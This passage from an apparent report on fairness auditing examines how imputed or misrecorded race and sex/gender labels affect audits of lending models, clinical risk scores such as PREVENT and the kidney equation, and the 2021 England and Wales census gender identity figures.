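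Other researchers are improving the probabilities. *Using Embedding Models to Improve Probabilistic Race Prediction* (2026) trains a language-based model on the census surname table to predict race from surnames missing from it. This could help include the roughly one in ten people the CFPB's method leaves out. *ℓBISG* needs only lists of names typical of a group, so it may be useful in countries that don't publish a full table of names by race. *Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) describes a proposal by Greengard and Gelman to use voter files that record where people with each surname live, which would remove the need to assume that surname and address are independent.

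Higher accuracy will not necessarily produce better audits. *STRATA* recommends reducing the mistakes that classify minority borrowers as white, even if other changes would improve overall accuracy more. None of these methods can identify a category that the census does not record, so Lebanese borrowers would still be classified as white however good the model became.

### The Ally settlement

The best-known enforcement case to use BISG concerned car loans from Ally Bank. Dealers arranged the loans and could add a markup to the bank's interest rate. In 2013 the CFPB alleged that minority borrowers had paid higher markups than white borrowers, and Ally agreed to a $98 million settlement. Nobody had recorded the borrowers' race, so the CFPB estimated it with BISG.

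Critics objected that the CFPB had not explained its method. After it published the 2014 paper, the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Whitepaper Issued by CFPB in Defense of Its Use of Proxy Statistical* (2014), a commentary by industry lawyers, argued that the CFPB was still making a more basic mistake by treating statistics alone as proof of discrimination. F&I Magazine's *CFPB Officials Acknowledge Issues With Proxy Methodology, American Banker Reports* (2015) described internal documents in which CFPB officials repeatedly acknowledged that the method might overestimate disparities in car lending. Two studies that checked BISG against reported race in mortgage data also found that it exaggerated disparities.

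The CFPB used probabilities instead of cut-offs, which avoids one source of exaggeration but not all of them. If dealers in mostly Black areas charge everyone more, an analyst who fits a line relating markups to the probability of being Black will attribute the local difference to race. Errors unrelated to markups, however, would have made the gap look smaller. The critics were therefore right that the estimate could have been too high, but this does not show that Ally's borrowers were treated equally. Checking would have required knowing the actual race of at least a sample of borrowers.

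Compensating borrowers is even harder than estimating the average gap between racial groups. An auditor can estimate that gap without knowing any individual's race, but someone must decide whether to compensate a borrower who has a 0.73 probability of belonging to the harmed group. Asking her what her race is would be better than applying a probability cut-off.

Congress later overturned the CFPB's guidance on car lending. According to a note now attached to the CFPB's *Semi-Annual Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2015), the guidance has no force, but Congress's decision did not change ECOA or Regulation B.

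### Fair-lending rules in 2026

US law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating someone differently because of race. Disparate impact means using a neutral policy that harms one group more than another without sufficient justification, even if nobody intended it. Disparate impact matters most for lending models, because a model that does not take race as an input can still reject Black applicants far more often than others.

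On 22 April 2026 the CFPB published a final rule that removes disparate impact from Regulation B, and the rule took effect on 21 July. The agency received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, but adopted the rule as proposed (Husch Blackwell, *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*). The CFPB concluded that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race does not cover the unintended effects of a policy (KPMG, *CFPB Final Rules Regulation B Section 1071 and Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026). In August, the Federal Trade Commission also stopped enforcing disparate-impact claims (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

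The courts may disagree with the CFPB. *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*, an analysis by another law firm, Greenberg Traurig, calls the outcome unclear. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers challenged the rule in federal court, according to Rouzer (2026) in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* reports that this is the second such lawsuit.

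While the rule stands, a gap estimated with BISG is no longer enough for the CFPB to bring a disparate-impact case under ECOA. The estimate could still help a bank check its own model or prompt an investigation of disparate treatment, which remains illegal. In state insurance regulation, Colorado's draft testing rules and a New York circular on insurers' use of AI also allow for inferred race when insurers have no direct data.

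The rule did not lift the general ban on asking borrowers about race, but Section 1071 of the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 requires lenders to collect data on applicants for small-business loans, including the race and sex of the owners. The CFPB revised its Section 1071 rule in 2026, changing which lenders and loans it covers and what lenders must report, and set the compliance date at 1 January 2028. Auditors could then test BISG on business loans as they have on mortgages. For car loans and credit cards, they will still have to estimate race unless borrowers volunteer it.

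## Broad and detailed race groups in clinical risk scores

Hospitals, unlike most lenders, usually record each patient's race. They use clinical risk scores to estimate how likely a patient is to become seriously ill, die or return to hospital. Researchers can therefore check whether a score works equally well for each recorded group, but the answer depends on how broad the groups are and how accurately race is recorded.

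### How an average hides a subgroup

A risk score might identify 80% of the patients who become ill in one subgroup but only 50% in a smaller subgroup within the same race category.

| | Became ill | Found by the score | Missed | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger subgroup | 900 | 720 | 180 | 80% |
| Smaller subgroup | 100 | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Broad group | 1,000 | 770 | 230 | 77% |

If the score found 78% of cases in another broad group, an auditor would see almost no gap between the two broad groups, although the score misses half the sick patients in the smaller subgroup. Even if it found none of the subgroup's 100 sick patients, it would still find 72% of cases in the broad group that includes them.

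### The Boston emergency department

Movva, Shanmugam and colleagues (2023) measured this effect in *Coarse race data conceals disparities in clinical risk score performance*, the study that began work on the problem in machine learning. They used records of 418,000 visits by 201,000 adults to a Boston hospital's emergency department. Patients had chosen either a broad category, such as "Asian", or a more specific one, such as "Asian - Chinese". This gave four broad groups (white, Black, Hispanic and Asian) and 26 detailed ones, which included separate groups for patients who chose only a broad category.

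The study tested five scores. Two were existing scores that doctors calculate from age and vital signs. The other three were models trained on the hospital's data: one predicted admission to hospital, one predicted death or transfer to intensive care within 12 hours, and one predicted a return visit within 72 hours. For each group, Movva and colleagues calculated the false positive rate, the false negative rate and two measures of how well a score separates patients who have the outcome from those who do not.

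In every broad group, the models performed significantly differently for some detailed groups. For example, the admission model worked less well for Colombian and Mexican patients than for Hispanic patients overall, and better for Salvadoran patients. The models predicted all three outcomes less well for Brazilian patients, whom the hospital codes as white, than for white patients overall.

Movva and colleagues compared how much performance varied across the four broad groups with how much it varied, on average, across the detailed groups inside each one. They did this for three outcomes and four measures. In nine of the 12 comparisons, performance varied more within the broad groups than between them, sometimes more than twice as much.

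Small groups vary more by chance, which could produce the same pattern. Movva and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using samples of the broad groups that matched the average size of the detailed groups, and the nine results held. But using the average size makes this a lenient test, because half of the detailed groups had fewer than 2,000 visits. Only about 3% of visits led to a return, so the 774 visits by Korean patients would include roughly 23 returns. The significance tests are good evidence that some differences are real, but the nine-to-three count probably exaggerates how large they are.

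### Unequal error rates from accurate risks

Much of the variation came from differences between groups in how common each outcome was. The hospital admitted Brazilian patients less often than other white patients, and the admission model missed more of the Brazilians who needed a bed but raised fewer false alarms.

Such a gap can appear even when a score estimates everyone's risk correctly, which is one reason *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (2025) urges care in comparing subgroups. For example, a score might correctly give every patient a risk of either 60% or 30%, and a hospital might flag those at 60%. In a group with 50 patients at each level, 45 become ill and the hospital misses 15 of them, or 33%. In a group with 20 patients at 60% and 80 at 30%, 36 become ill and it misses 24, or 67%. The second group is worse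 off, but retraining the model on the same information would not help. The hospital would need better tests or a lower threshold.

In Boston, Movva and colleagues also found that, for some of the scores, the gap between predicted and actual risk varied across detailed groups. The same symptom or illness could predict different outcomes in different groups. Nurses also rate each patient's urgency from 1 to 5 on arrival, and in three of the four broad groups, the relationship between this rating and death or intensive care varied between detailed groups. Nurses may judge urgency less accurately for some patients than for others, and a model that relies on the rating will reproduce those errors.

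### Later tests on heart-risk equations

Two large Californian studies have since tested PREVENT on detailed race groups. PREVENT is a set of equations that the American Heart Association published in 2023 to predict heart disease and stroke without using race. In *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander Groups*, Au, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed 542,848 patients in Southern California for up to ten years. They divided the basic equation's predicted risk by the observed risk, so a ratio above 1 means the equation overestimated risk.

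| Group | People | Predicted ÷ observed risk | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 424,277 | 0.84 | 0.83–0.85 |
| Asian | 110,855 | 1.18 | 1.14–1.21 |
| Korean | 5,843 | 1.39 | 1.24–1.56 |
| Chinese | 13,874 | 1.29 | 1.19–1.40 |
| Filipino | 35,490 | 1.06 | 1.02–1.11 |
| Pacific Islander | 7,716 | 0.86 | 0.76–0.95 |

Doctors who trust the equation may give Korean patients drugs they do not need and fail to treat Pacific Islanders who need them. The federal race standard combined Asians and Pacific Islanders until 1997, and some datasets still do. Based on the study's event counts, the ratio for the combined group would be about 1.15, so an auditor would conclude that the equation overestimates risk for Pacific Islanders when it actually underestimates their risk.

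In *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, Yan, Bacong and colleagues (2025) studied 361,778 patients in Northern California. They measured how steeply observed risk rises with predicted risk. The ideal slope is 1, and a lower slope suggests that the equation predicts too much disease. The slope was 0.84 for Asian patients overall, 0.73 for Chinese patients and 0.99 for Indian patients. A good slope does not guarantee a correct average, and predicted risk was at least 23% too high for every Asian subgroup, including Indian patients.

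These studies only partly support the Boston result. In Southern California, the ratios varied about as much among Asian subgroups as among the white, Asian and Pacific Islander groups. In Northern California, the slopes varied somewhat less among Asian subgroups than among broad groups, and hardly varied among Hispanic subgroups (0.95 to 1.04). But half the Hispanic patients there were classified as "other Hispanic", a category that could itself hide differences.

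The two studies' results also differ for particular groups. The equation overestimated Filipino patients' risk by at least 23% in the north but by only 6% in the south. The studies used different definitions of heart disease, which may explain part of the gap. Still, a hospital that adopted another health system's correction for Filipino patients could make its predictions worse.

### Patients' answers and hospital records

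All these comparisons depend on the race listed in patients' health records. Ouyang, Limburg and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the impact of discordant and missing demographic information*, linked the health records of 5.86 million American patients to their census and survey answers. Race was missing from 19.3% of the health records and differed from the census answer in another 8.0%. Disagreement was lowest for white, Black and Asian patients and highest for American Indians, Pacific Islanders and multiracial people. Clerical error doesn't explain all of the disagreement, since some people change their own answers between censuses.

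Asking patients directly gives a cleaner comparison. Freed, Bogan and colleagues (2024), in *Error Rates in Race and Ethnicity Designation Across Large Pediatric Health Systems*, asked 4,333 parents in Michigan for their child's race, offering the same options as each hospital system's records. Exact matches ranged from 41% to 78%. The researchers then merged the answers into broad groups, counting a child of several races in one minority group. The table gives the share of children whose record matched the parent's answer, with blank records counted as mismatches.

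| Parent's answer | System A (17 race options) | System B (6 options) | System C (49 options) |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 96% | 87% | 77% |
| Black | 90% | 71% | 91% |
| Asian | 79% | 52% | 44% |
| American Indian or Pacific Islander | 32% | 24% | 0 of 7 |
| Middle Eastern | 16% | no such option | 56% |
| Hispanic (separate question) | 81% | 79% | 33% |

The records missed many Black children but rarely listed other children as Black. When a record listed a child as Black, the parent agreed at least 97% of the time. System A's records listed 33 of 51 Middle Eastern children as white even though the system had a Middle Eastern option, so adding an option does not ensure that people use it.

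Freed and colleagues warn that more categories create more room for error. This is almost bound to be true of exact matches, because "Asian" in a record does not match "Chinese" from a parent. But offering detailed options does not seem to make the broad groups unreliable. After detailed categories were merged into broad ones, the system with six options did worst overall. Its records matched parents' answers for 79% of children, compared with 82% for the system with 49 options and 88% for the one with 17.

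The ethnicity in English health records also matches the census more often for some groups than for others. According to the Office for National Statistics (ONS), it matches the 2021 census for more than 95% of White British people but for fewer than 7% of Gypsy or Irish Traveller people. Some health datasets have no Gypsy or Irish Traveller category.

### How the entries get there

Front-desk staff often enter a patient's race at the first visit and may never correct it at later ones. Freed and colleagues note that staff who feel uncomfortable asking may enter their own guess. Cowden, Drake and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of Race and Ethnicity Data in the Pediatric Electronic Health Record*, report that staff at a children's hospital in Kansas City also guessed. The hospital's software confused staff and families because its "Ethnicity" field covered only Hispanic origin, while its "Nationality"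 field was meant for ethnic background. The hospital's records identified only 35% of the children whose families reported more than one race or ethnicity.

Other entries come from online forms, other clinics' files, or default values that nobody changes. Software may also convert written answers into official categories, and clinics adopt new federal categories at different times. The same column can therefore contain a patient's own answer, a receptionist's guess and an old code.

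Confusion over words may also cause misclassification. Rusk, Chamberlain and colleagues (2025), in *Racial Misclassification of American Indian and Alaska Native People*, studied smoking in a Minnesota county and found 1,271 people with at least one record listing them as American Indian or Alaska Native. They judged 225 of these people (17.7%) to be misclassified. Of the 225, 200 had needed interpreters, mostly for languages from the Indian subcontinent and Southeast Asia, so someone may have picked "American Indian" for a patient from India. Between 8% and 23% of the misclassified people smoked in any given year, compared with 39% to 47% of the confirmed group, so including them would have made smoking among American Indians look less common.

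Ouyang and colleagues found that missing and mismatched race entries affected estimated group differences for all 50 health outcomes they examined. For Pacific Islanders, the rate of type 2 diabetes diagnoses changed by 24%. Error rates also vary between hospitals. *Race and Ethnicity Misclassification in Hospital Discharge Data* reports that misrecorded race in Florida had little effect on statewide rates of severe illness in childbirth, except for American Indians, but could lower the rates for several groups at individual hospitals. An auditor should therefore check a sample of the hospital's own patients instead of using the state's error rate.

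### Race as an input in the kidney equation

When race is an input to a score, a wrong entry changes that patient's result. The best-known example is the equation for estimating kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. The standard American equation of 2009 used age, sex and creatinine, then multiplied the result by 1.159 for Black patients. Its developers had found that, at the same measured kidney function, Black participants in their studies had more creatinine on average than other participants.

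For a 50-year-old man with a creatinine level of 3.6 milligrams per decilitre, the equations give these estimates:

| Equation | If the record lists him as Black | If it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 2009, with race | 21.5 | 18.6 |
| 2021, without race | 19.7 | 19.7 |

In the United States, a patient not yet on dialysis can start building up waiting time for a transplant once the estimate falls to 20. Under the 2009 equation, a white man with these results qualified at once, but a Black man with the same results had to become sicker first.

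The equation allowed only two values, Black and non-Black, and had no rule for a patient with one Black parent, so the result depended on how someone had filled in the record. *Knowledge Architecture for Race and Ethnic Group Defining in Learning Health Systems* cites a comparison in which health records listed only 70.9% of self-identified Black patients as Black. A laboratory that took race from such records would have left out the multiplier for the other 29.1%.

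In 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended an equation that its developers had refitted without race. The transplant network later required hospitals to correct waiting times for Black patients whom the old equation had delayed.

Removing race from the kidney function equation changed the errors but did not eliminate them. In the developers' tests, the 2009 equation overestimated kidney function by about 4 units for Black patients and was nearly right for everyone else. The new equation underestimates it by about 4 units for Black patients and overestimates it by about 4 for others. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, makes the estimate more accurate and narrows the difference between the groups without using race, but requires another test.

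Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, argues that leaving race out of risk estimates would generally harm patients of all races, because doctors make better decisions when they know more. For example, a doctor might treat anyone whose risk is above 10%. If patients with the same test results have a risk of 8% in one racial group and 14% in another, a race-free score might give both 11%, and the first group would get treatment it does not need. For another set of test results, the risks might be 6% and 12% and the race-free score 9%, so the second group would miss treatment it needs.

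This is a serious argument when race adds information that the tests miss and the decision affects only the patient. It is weaker for the kidney equation, which helped decide who could join the waiting list for scarce organs. It also depends on race being recorded correctly and the category being informative. In Boston, patients who identified as Cape Verdean, African or Caribbean had fewer other illnesses than those who answered only "Black", but a single multiplier would apply the same adjustment to both groups.

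The Undark opinion piece *Medicine's Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026) praises PREVENT as a race-neutral and highly accurate replacement for an older equation. But the Californian researchers needed records with detailed race data to detect PREVENT's errors for Korean and Chinese patients.

### What detail costs

In the first example, the score found 50 of the 100 sick patients in the smaller subgroup. The 95% interval around that rate runs from about 40% to 60%, so the auditor can be confident that the score works worse for this subgroup than for the larger one. But it can take far more than 100 patients to find 100 who became ill. In Boston, about 6% of visits ended in death or intensive care, so 100 such cases would require nearly 1,700 visits, and half of the detailed groups had fewer visits than that. With only 20 sick patients, 10 of whom the score found, the interval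 would run from about 30% to 70%.

An unequal risk score can look fair when its performance is estimated imprecisely. The model in *P-WIN deployment*, which predicts when children in intensive care will deteriorate, detected 83% of events in white children and 57% in Black children (interval 33% to 81%). The paper concludes that the model was fair because the difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.07). But a 26-point gap with this much uncertainty does not show that the model works equally well for both groups, and it is a reason to collect more data.

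The opposite mistake, a false alarm, becomes more likely as the number of groups grows. An auditor who tests 26 groups on 12 measures makes 312 comparisons and should expect about 16 false alarms at the usual 5% threshold, even if the score works equally well for every group. Movva and colleagues used a stricter threshold to prevent this, which also makes real differences harder to detect. *Evaluating Intersectional Fairness across Clinical Machine Learning Use Cases using Fairlogue* (Souligne and Subbian, 2026) tested two clinical models on groups defined by both race and gender. The gaps were larger than for race or gender alone, but most were about as large as one would expect if group membership were random.

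Using detailed groups also puts privacy at risk. A table of diagnoses for Hondurans in their seventies at one clinic might describe a single person whom neighbours could recognise. For this reason, Movva and colleagues left out diagnoses that appeared fewer than ten times in a detailed group.

Merging small groups avoids some of these problems but can make the result unusable. *Algorithmic bias in surgical risk prediction models* describes a test of four models on 112,077 patients who had surgery for bowel cancer. The models passed the four-fifths rule for Black patients compared with white patients and failed it only for "Other", a mixed category that may have included patients whose race was recorded incorrectly. A hospital could not tell from this result which patients the models work poorly for.

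It is usually better to collect detailed answers and merge them later, which the 2024 US federal race standard allows. England's health records contain more than 250 ethnic subgroups, but most studies merge them into five or six, according to *Ethnicity data resource in population-wide health records*.

### Sharing information between groups

An auditor does not have to choose between a noisy figure for a small group and an average that hides it. A method called partial pooling combines the two:

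estimate = w × subgroup's rate + (1 − w) × broad group's rate

The weight w is between 0 and 1. It is larger when the subgroup has more data or when subgroups tend to differ more from one another:

w = variance between subgroups ÷ (variance between subgroups + sampling variance)

Statisticians usually estimate the variance between subgroups from all the subgroups together. If the true rates typically differ from the broad group's 77% by about 10 percentage points, the example gives:

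| Sick patients in the subgroup | Subgroup's own rate | w | Pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 50% (40–60%) | 0.80 | 55% (47–64%) |
| 20 | 50% (30–70%) | 0.44 | 65% (50–80%) |

The pooled intervals are narrower, and one unlucky sample is less likely to cause a false alarm. But with 20 patients, pooling also cuts the apparent gap from 27 points to 12. If the score really misses half the sick patients in this subgroup, the pooled estimate greatly understates the harm. An auditor should therefore publish both the pooled and unpooled figures.

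The result also depends on which groups the auditor treats as related. Pooling Pacific Islanders with Asians would move the Pacific Islanders' PREVENT ratio from 0.86 towards 1.18, further from the truth. Official categories are a convenient way to choose related groups, but the auditor should first check that the groups' results are similar.

Developers can share information in a similar way when they adjust a model, by keeping one set of predictors for everyone and changing only how the score translates into risk for each group. This takes much less data than building separate models. *Cardiovascular disease risk prediction in multi-ethnic Asian populations* tested this approach in Singapore, adjusting an American heart-risk equation separately for Chinese, Malay and Indian men and women. The adjusted equation predicted risk better than the original, but in a second set of residents it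 still misjudged risk for Chinese men and women and Malay women.

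## Sex and gender questions in official data and their use in models

Census files, loan records and health records nearly always include a sex column with two values. An auditor can use it to compare women with men, but not to find out how a model treats transgender people, who are spread across both values. In 2021 the Office for National Statistics tried to count them by adding a question on gender identity to the census of England and Wales. Some people seem to have misread it, and even a few wrong answers can make the label unreliable for such a small group.

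### The 2021 question

The form asked for everyone's sex and offered only "Female" and "Male" as answers. ONS's *Census 2031* (2025), a consultation paper on the next census, reports that the guidance told anyone unsure to use the sex on their birth certificate or Gender Recognition Certificate, a document that changes a person's legal sex. A later question, voluntary and only for people aged 16 or over, was "Is the gender you identify with the same as your sex registered at ..." Anyone who ticked "No" could write in a gender identity.

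ONS's *Gender identity, England and Wales* (2023) reports that 45.4 million people (93.5%) answered "Yes", 262,000 (0.5%) answered "No" and 2.9 million (6.0%) left the question blank. ONS counted everyone who answered "No" as trans. About 118,000 of them gave no specific identity, according to PinkNews' *Size of England and Wales' LGBTQ+ population confirmed for first time* (2023). ONS classified the rest as trans men (48,000), trans women (48,000), non-binary (30,000) or having another identity (18,000).

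### Answers from people with weaker English

Two London boroughs, Newham (1.51%) and Brent (1.31%), had the highest recorded shares of trans people. Michael Biggs, an Oxford sociologist, found it implausible that Newham had more trans people than Brighton. In *Counting transgender people in Britain*, he argues that the question confused many people, especially those with weak English. People whose main language was not English (or Welsh, in Wales) made up 10% of adults but 29% of those who ticked "No".

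Scotland's 2022 census is a useful check because it asked a plainer question: "Do you consider yourself to be trans, or have a trans history?" The form also defined "trans", gave examples and put the question directly after the one on sex. ONS (2025) compares the two censuses.

| Main language and level of English | Trans, England and Wales | Trans, Scotland | Uncertain answers, England and Wales |
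|---|---|---|---|
| English is the main language | 0.42% | 0.43% | 60% |
| Another language, speaks English well | 1.48% | 0.65% | 87% |
| Another language, speaks English poorly or not at all | 2.24% | 0.47% | 90% |

The proportions of people recorded as trans in England and Wales and in Scotland almost match among those whose main language is English, but differ widely among everyone else. If people with another main language in England and Wales had answered "No" only as often as such people in Scotland said they were trans, the total would have been about 214,000 (0.44% of adults, the same as in Scotland) instead of 262,000. This is a rough calculation, since migrants to the two places may differ, but it implies about 48,000 mistaken answers, which would require only one in a hundred people with another main language to misread the question.

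The last column of the table comes from ONS's attempt to sort the "No" answers by how clear they were. Of the people who answered "No", 32% wrote something plainly trans, such as "non-binary", or an identity that differed from their answer to the sex question. 45% wrote nothing, and 23% wrote an identity that matched their sex, such as "man" after "male". ONS treats the last two groups as uncertain.

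Someone who gave his sex as male and his identity as "man" could have ticked "No" by mistake, or he could be a trans man who gave the sex he lives as. Sex Matters, a campaign group on whose board Biggs sits, notes in *The ONS should admit its gender-identity question failed* that 68% of those classified as trans men had answered "male" to the sex question. Fewer than 6,000 people hold the certificate that would entitle them to do so under the guidance. But trans people without a certificate may have ignored the guidance, so the 68% does not measure how many answers were mistaken. ONS linked some answers to birth registrations and confirmed that it had wrongly recorded some people as trans, but the linked data were too limited to show how many.

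### The regulator's decision

In November 2023 the ONS said that the patterns were consistent with people misreading the question but did not prove that they had, and that it could not tell whether the total was too high or too low. The total could be too low because 11 times as many people left the question blank as answered "No", and some of those who left it blank may have been trans.

ONS also argued that the total agreed with the GP Patient Survey, a large survey of patients in England. But that survey's question was very similar, so the same people could have misread both.

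The Scottish results, published in June 2024, changed ONS's position. On 5 September, ONS asked the Office for Statistics Regulation (OSR), which checks official figures against a code of practice, to withdraw the statistics' accreditation. OSR agreed a week later, and the statistics became "official statistics in development". OSR's *Review of statistics on gender identity* (2024) concludes that the question "did not work as intended" and criticises ONS for defending its figures instead of explaining their uncertainty. OSR admits it had not spotted the risk during development either.

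Biggs traces the question's wording to a trans campaigning organisation in 2007, and some users of the statistics told OSR that interest groups had captured ONS. OSR found no evidence of this. It also judged "1 in 200" unlikely to be materially misleading as a national estimate, because other sources give similar figures. Canada's 2021 census found 0.33%, and American surveys have found 0.3% to 0.6%.

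ONS currently has high confidence in the data's rough national total and in its findings about age, sexual orientation, housing and health. It advises caution with the figures for local areas, ethnic groups and religion. It tells people not to use the separate counts of trans men, trans women and non-binary people, or the figures on trans people's qualifications.

### Why small groups are fragile

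Suppose a census office surveys a million people, of whom 5,000 are trans. All 5,000 answer correctly, but 0.3% of the other 995,000 misread the question and mistakenly report that they are trans. The office then records 7,985 people as trans, of whom 2,985 (37%) are not.

The same rate of misreading would hardly affect a large group:

| True size of the group | People added by mistake | Share of the recorded group who are errors |
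|---|---|---|
| 500,000 (50%) | 1,500 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 (10%) | 2,700 | 2.6% |
| 5,000 (0.5%) | 2,985 | 37% |
| 1,000 (0.1%) | 2,997 | 75% |

Mistakes in the other direction matter much less. If 0.3% of the 5,000 trans people also misread the question, the group would lose only 15 members.

A total can be correct even when many of the labels are wrong. If 2,985 of the trans people had left the question blank, the office would have recorded the true number, 5,000, but about 60% of the people it recorded as trans would not have been trans. OSR could therefore reasonably accept "1 in 200" as an estimate while withdrawing accreditation. A planner may need only the total, but a fairness audit requires the right people to be in the group.

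### What the errors do to an audit

The damage from misreading the question depends on who misreads it. In the table below, a bank approves 60% of applicants who are not trans, and 37% of the people recorded as trans were recorded that way by mistake.

| Approval rate of trans applicants | Approval rate of people who misread | Recorded trans rate | True gap | Measured gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 60% | 41% | 30 points | 19 points |
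| 30% | 20% | 26% | 30 points | 34 points |
| 60% | 20% | 45% | none | 15 points |

In the first row, the people who misread the question are like everyone else, and the gap shrinks as the earlier formula for label error predicts. In the other two rows, they are people the bank usually refuses, perhaps recent migrants with short credit histories. The last row is the most misleading because the bank treats trans applicants like anyone else, but an auditor would report discrimination against them and miss the low approval rate among migrants.

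Something similar seems to have happened with qualifications. People recorded as trans were more likely than others to have no qualifications in England and Wales, but less likely in Scotland. Of those recorded as trans with no qualifications in England and Wales, 87% had given uncertain answers. Biggs also criticises an article in *BMJ Open* that used the GP Patient Survey to report that trans people had three times the average risk of dementia. People with dementia may be more likely to tick the wrong box, which could produce this result even if trans people had no extra risk.

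Combining gender identity with race makes the problem worse. Among people recorded as trans, 92% of those in the Black ethnic group and 91% of those in the Asian ethnic group had given uncertain answers. An auditor who used these labels to test a model on Black trans people would mostly be testing it on people whose trans status is unclear.

Auditors could copy a simple check that ONS used on its findings. ONS tested whether each pattern held if anywhere from none to all of the uncertain answers were wrong. The recorded share of trans people is 1.00% at ages 16 to 24 and 0.22% at 75 and over. If every uncertain answer was wrong, the shares fall to 0.63% and 0.01%. Young people are more likely to be trans either way, but the figure for the oldest group could be almost entirely error.

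A finding can also hold even if the data describe the group inaccurately. ONS is confident that people who are lesbian, gay, bisexual or of another minority orientation are more likely than straight people to be trans (5.78% against 0.32%). Biggs points out that most of the people ONS recorded as trans were heterosexual, whereas the great majority in Scotland were not. ONS's finding can be true despite the number of heterosexuals in its trans group, because straight people are about nine-tenths of adults, so 0.32% of them make up around half of that group.

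### The Sullivan review

In February 2024 the British government commissioned Alice Sullivan, a professor at University College London, to review how public bodies record sex and gender. Sullivan examined more than 800 datasets, surveys and policies, and concluded that "sex" no longer has a stable meaning in official records (*Review of data, statistics and research on sex and gender*, 2025). Some organisations record sex at birth, some record legal sex and others record gender identity, often without saying which. One data system for Scottish rape crisis centres has a single "gender" field with the values male, female, intersex, gender queer and other.

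Sullivan recommends that public bodies ask for sex by default, with two answers and a note that the question means sex at birth. For bodies that also want to know about trans identity, Sullivan recommends a separate question, but not the one from the 2021 census. The review's argument against a combined field is sound on measurement grounds. One trans woman might choose "female" from that Scottish list and another "other", so an auditor could not isolate trans people or compare the sexes accurately.

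The choice of sex at birth as the default is more contested. In the first peer-reviewed response, Jay Todd and Felicity Callard argue that the Sullivan Review would exclude trans people from research and that it wrongly treats trans people's own accounts of their sex or gender as unscientific. According to the University of Glasgow's *UK research and trans inclusion threatened by Sullivan Review recommendations* (2026), they also object that some recommendations encourage researchers to record sex by observation, which could misclassify people whether or not they are trans. Race data from police stops and clinics give some support to that objection, since observers often record something other than the person's own answer.

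Keyne Walker of TransActual, a trans campaign group, told Personnel Today that the proposals would make data on sex and gender "far less reliable". This could happen if trans people refused to state their sex at birth or gave a false answer. Such responses would barely change comparisons of women with men, because trans people are about 0.5% of the population, but they could ruin the comparisons of trans people with others that the separate question is meant to allow. A statistical office could test Walker's prediction by sending different versions of the questions to random samples of households.

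### Plans for 2031

In its consultation paper, ONS lists sex as "essential" for the 2031 census, expects to keep the question on sexual orientation, and marks gender identity as "More information needed". The consultation closed in February 2026 with 722 responses, and ONS (2026) promised a full report on the topics later in the year. Parliament will confirm the final questions.

The sex question may also change. In April 2025 the UK Supreme Court ruled that "sex" in the Equality Act 2010 means biological sex, and ONS is writing a new standard question to take account of the ruling. ONS will not redefine older data, because it cannot change the basis on which people answered. A researcher who compares census data from 2021 and 2031 may therefore be comparing legal sex with biological sex. Because so few people hold gender recognition certificates, the difference would be tiny for most purposes,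 but not for a study of trans people.

Britain still has no agreed question on gender identity. The Government Analysis Function has archived the old advice in its *Gender identity data harmonisation guidance*, and ONS planned in *Developing harmonised standards for sex and gender identity* (2024) to publish research for a replacement in autumn 2026. ONS will run a trial census in 2027 with about 220,000 households. *Civil servants back down on plans to quiz people* (2026), a Daily Mail report, says the trial will leave out gender identity. The omission removes one chance to test a new wording on a large scale, but it does not settle whether the 2031 census will ask about gender identity, since ONS describes the trial mainly as a test of how to collect answers.

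Australia introduced its own version in August 2026. Mcguirk (2026), in *Australia adds optional gender identity and sexual orientation questions to census*, reports that people aged 16 and over could choose man, woman, nonbinary, another term or "prefer not to answer". Named options should give analysts more information than the bare "No" that nearly half of the recorded trans people in England and Wales gave.

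### Sex and gender in US federal data

The US census and the American Community Survey (ACS) ask for each person's sex and offer two answers, male and female. Every fairness benchmark built on the ACS, including Folktables, has the same two values. Neither has asked about gender identity except in a trial. Fox 13 reported that the Census Bureau sent test questions to several hundred thousand households in August 2024. One aim was to study what happens when one person answers for the whole household, since that person may not know that another member is trans.

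The trial followed advice from the National Academies, which advise the US government on science. In *Measuring Sex, Gender Identity, and Sexual Orientation* (2022), they recommended a pair of questions, known as the two-step method:

1. What sex were you assigned at birth, on your original birth certificate? (Female or male.)
2. What is your current gender? (Female, male, transgender, or a different term that the person writes in. American Indian and Alaska Native respondents can also choose Two-Spirit.)

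An analyst counts someone as trans if their answers on sex at birth and gender differ, or if they choose "transgender". The questions use plainer words than the English question, and respondents don't have to compare their gender with their registered sex in a single step. The National Academies and Sullivan agree that sex and gender identity need separate questions, but disagree about which to collect by default. The National Academies would normally collect gender and add sex at birth only when a study needs it.

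The two-step method also has the rare-group problem, because a mistake in either answer can record someone as trans who isn't. If 0.1% of the 995,000 people in the earlier example made one such mistake, 17% of the people recorded as trans would be misclassified. To catch these mistakes, the federal National Crime Victimization Survey read people's answers back to them and asked whether they were correct. If that caught nine in ten mistakes, the share would fall to 2%.

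The extra label in that survey also allows comparisons that the two-valued sex column does not. Flores, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Gender Identity Disparities in Criminal Victimization*, used it to estimate that trans people were victims of violence about four times as often as others, at 86 against 22 per 1,000 people a year.

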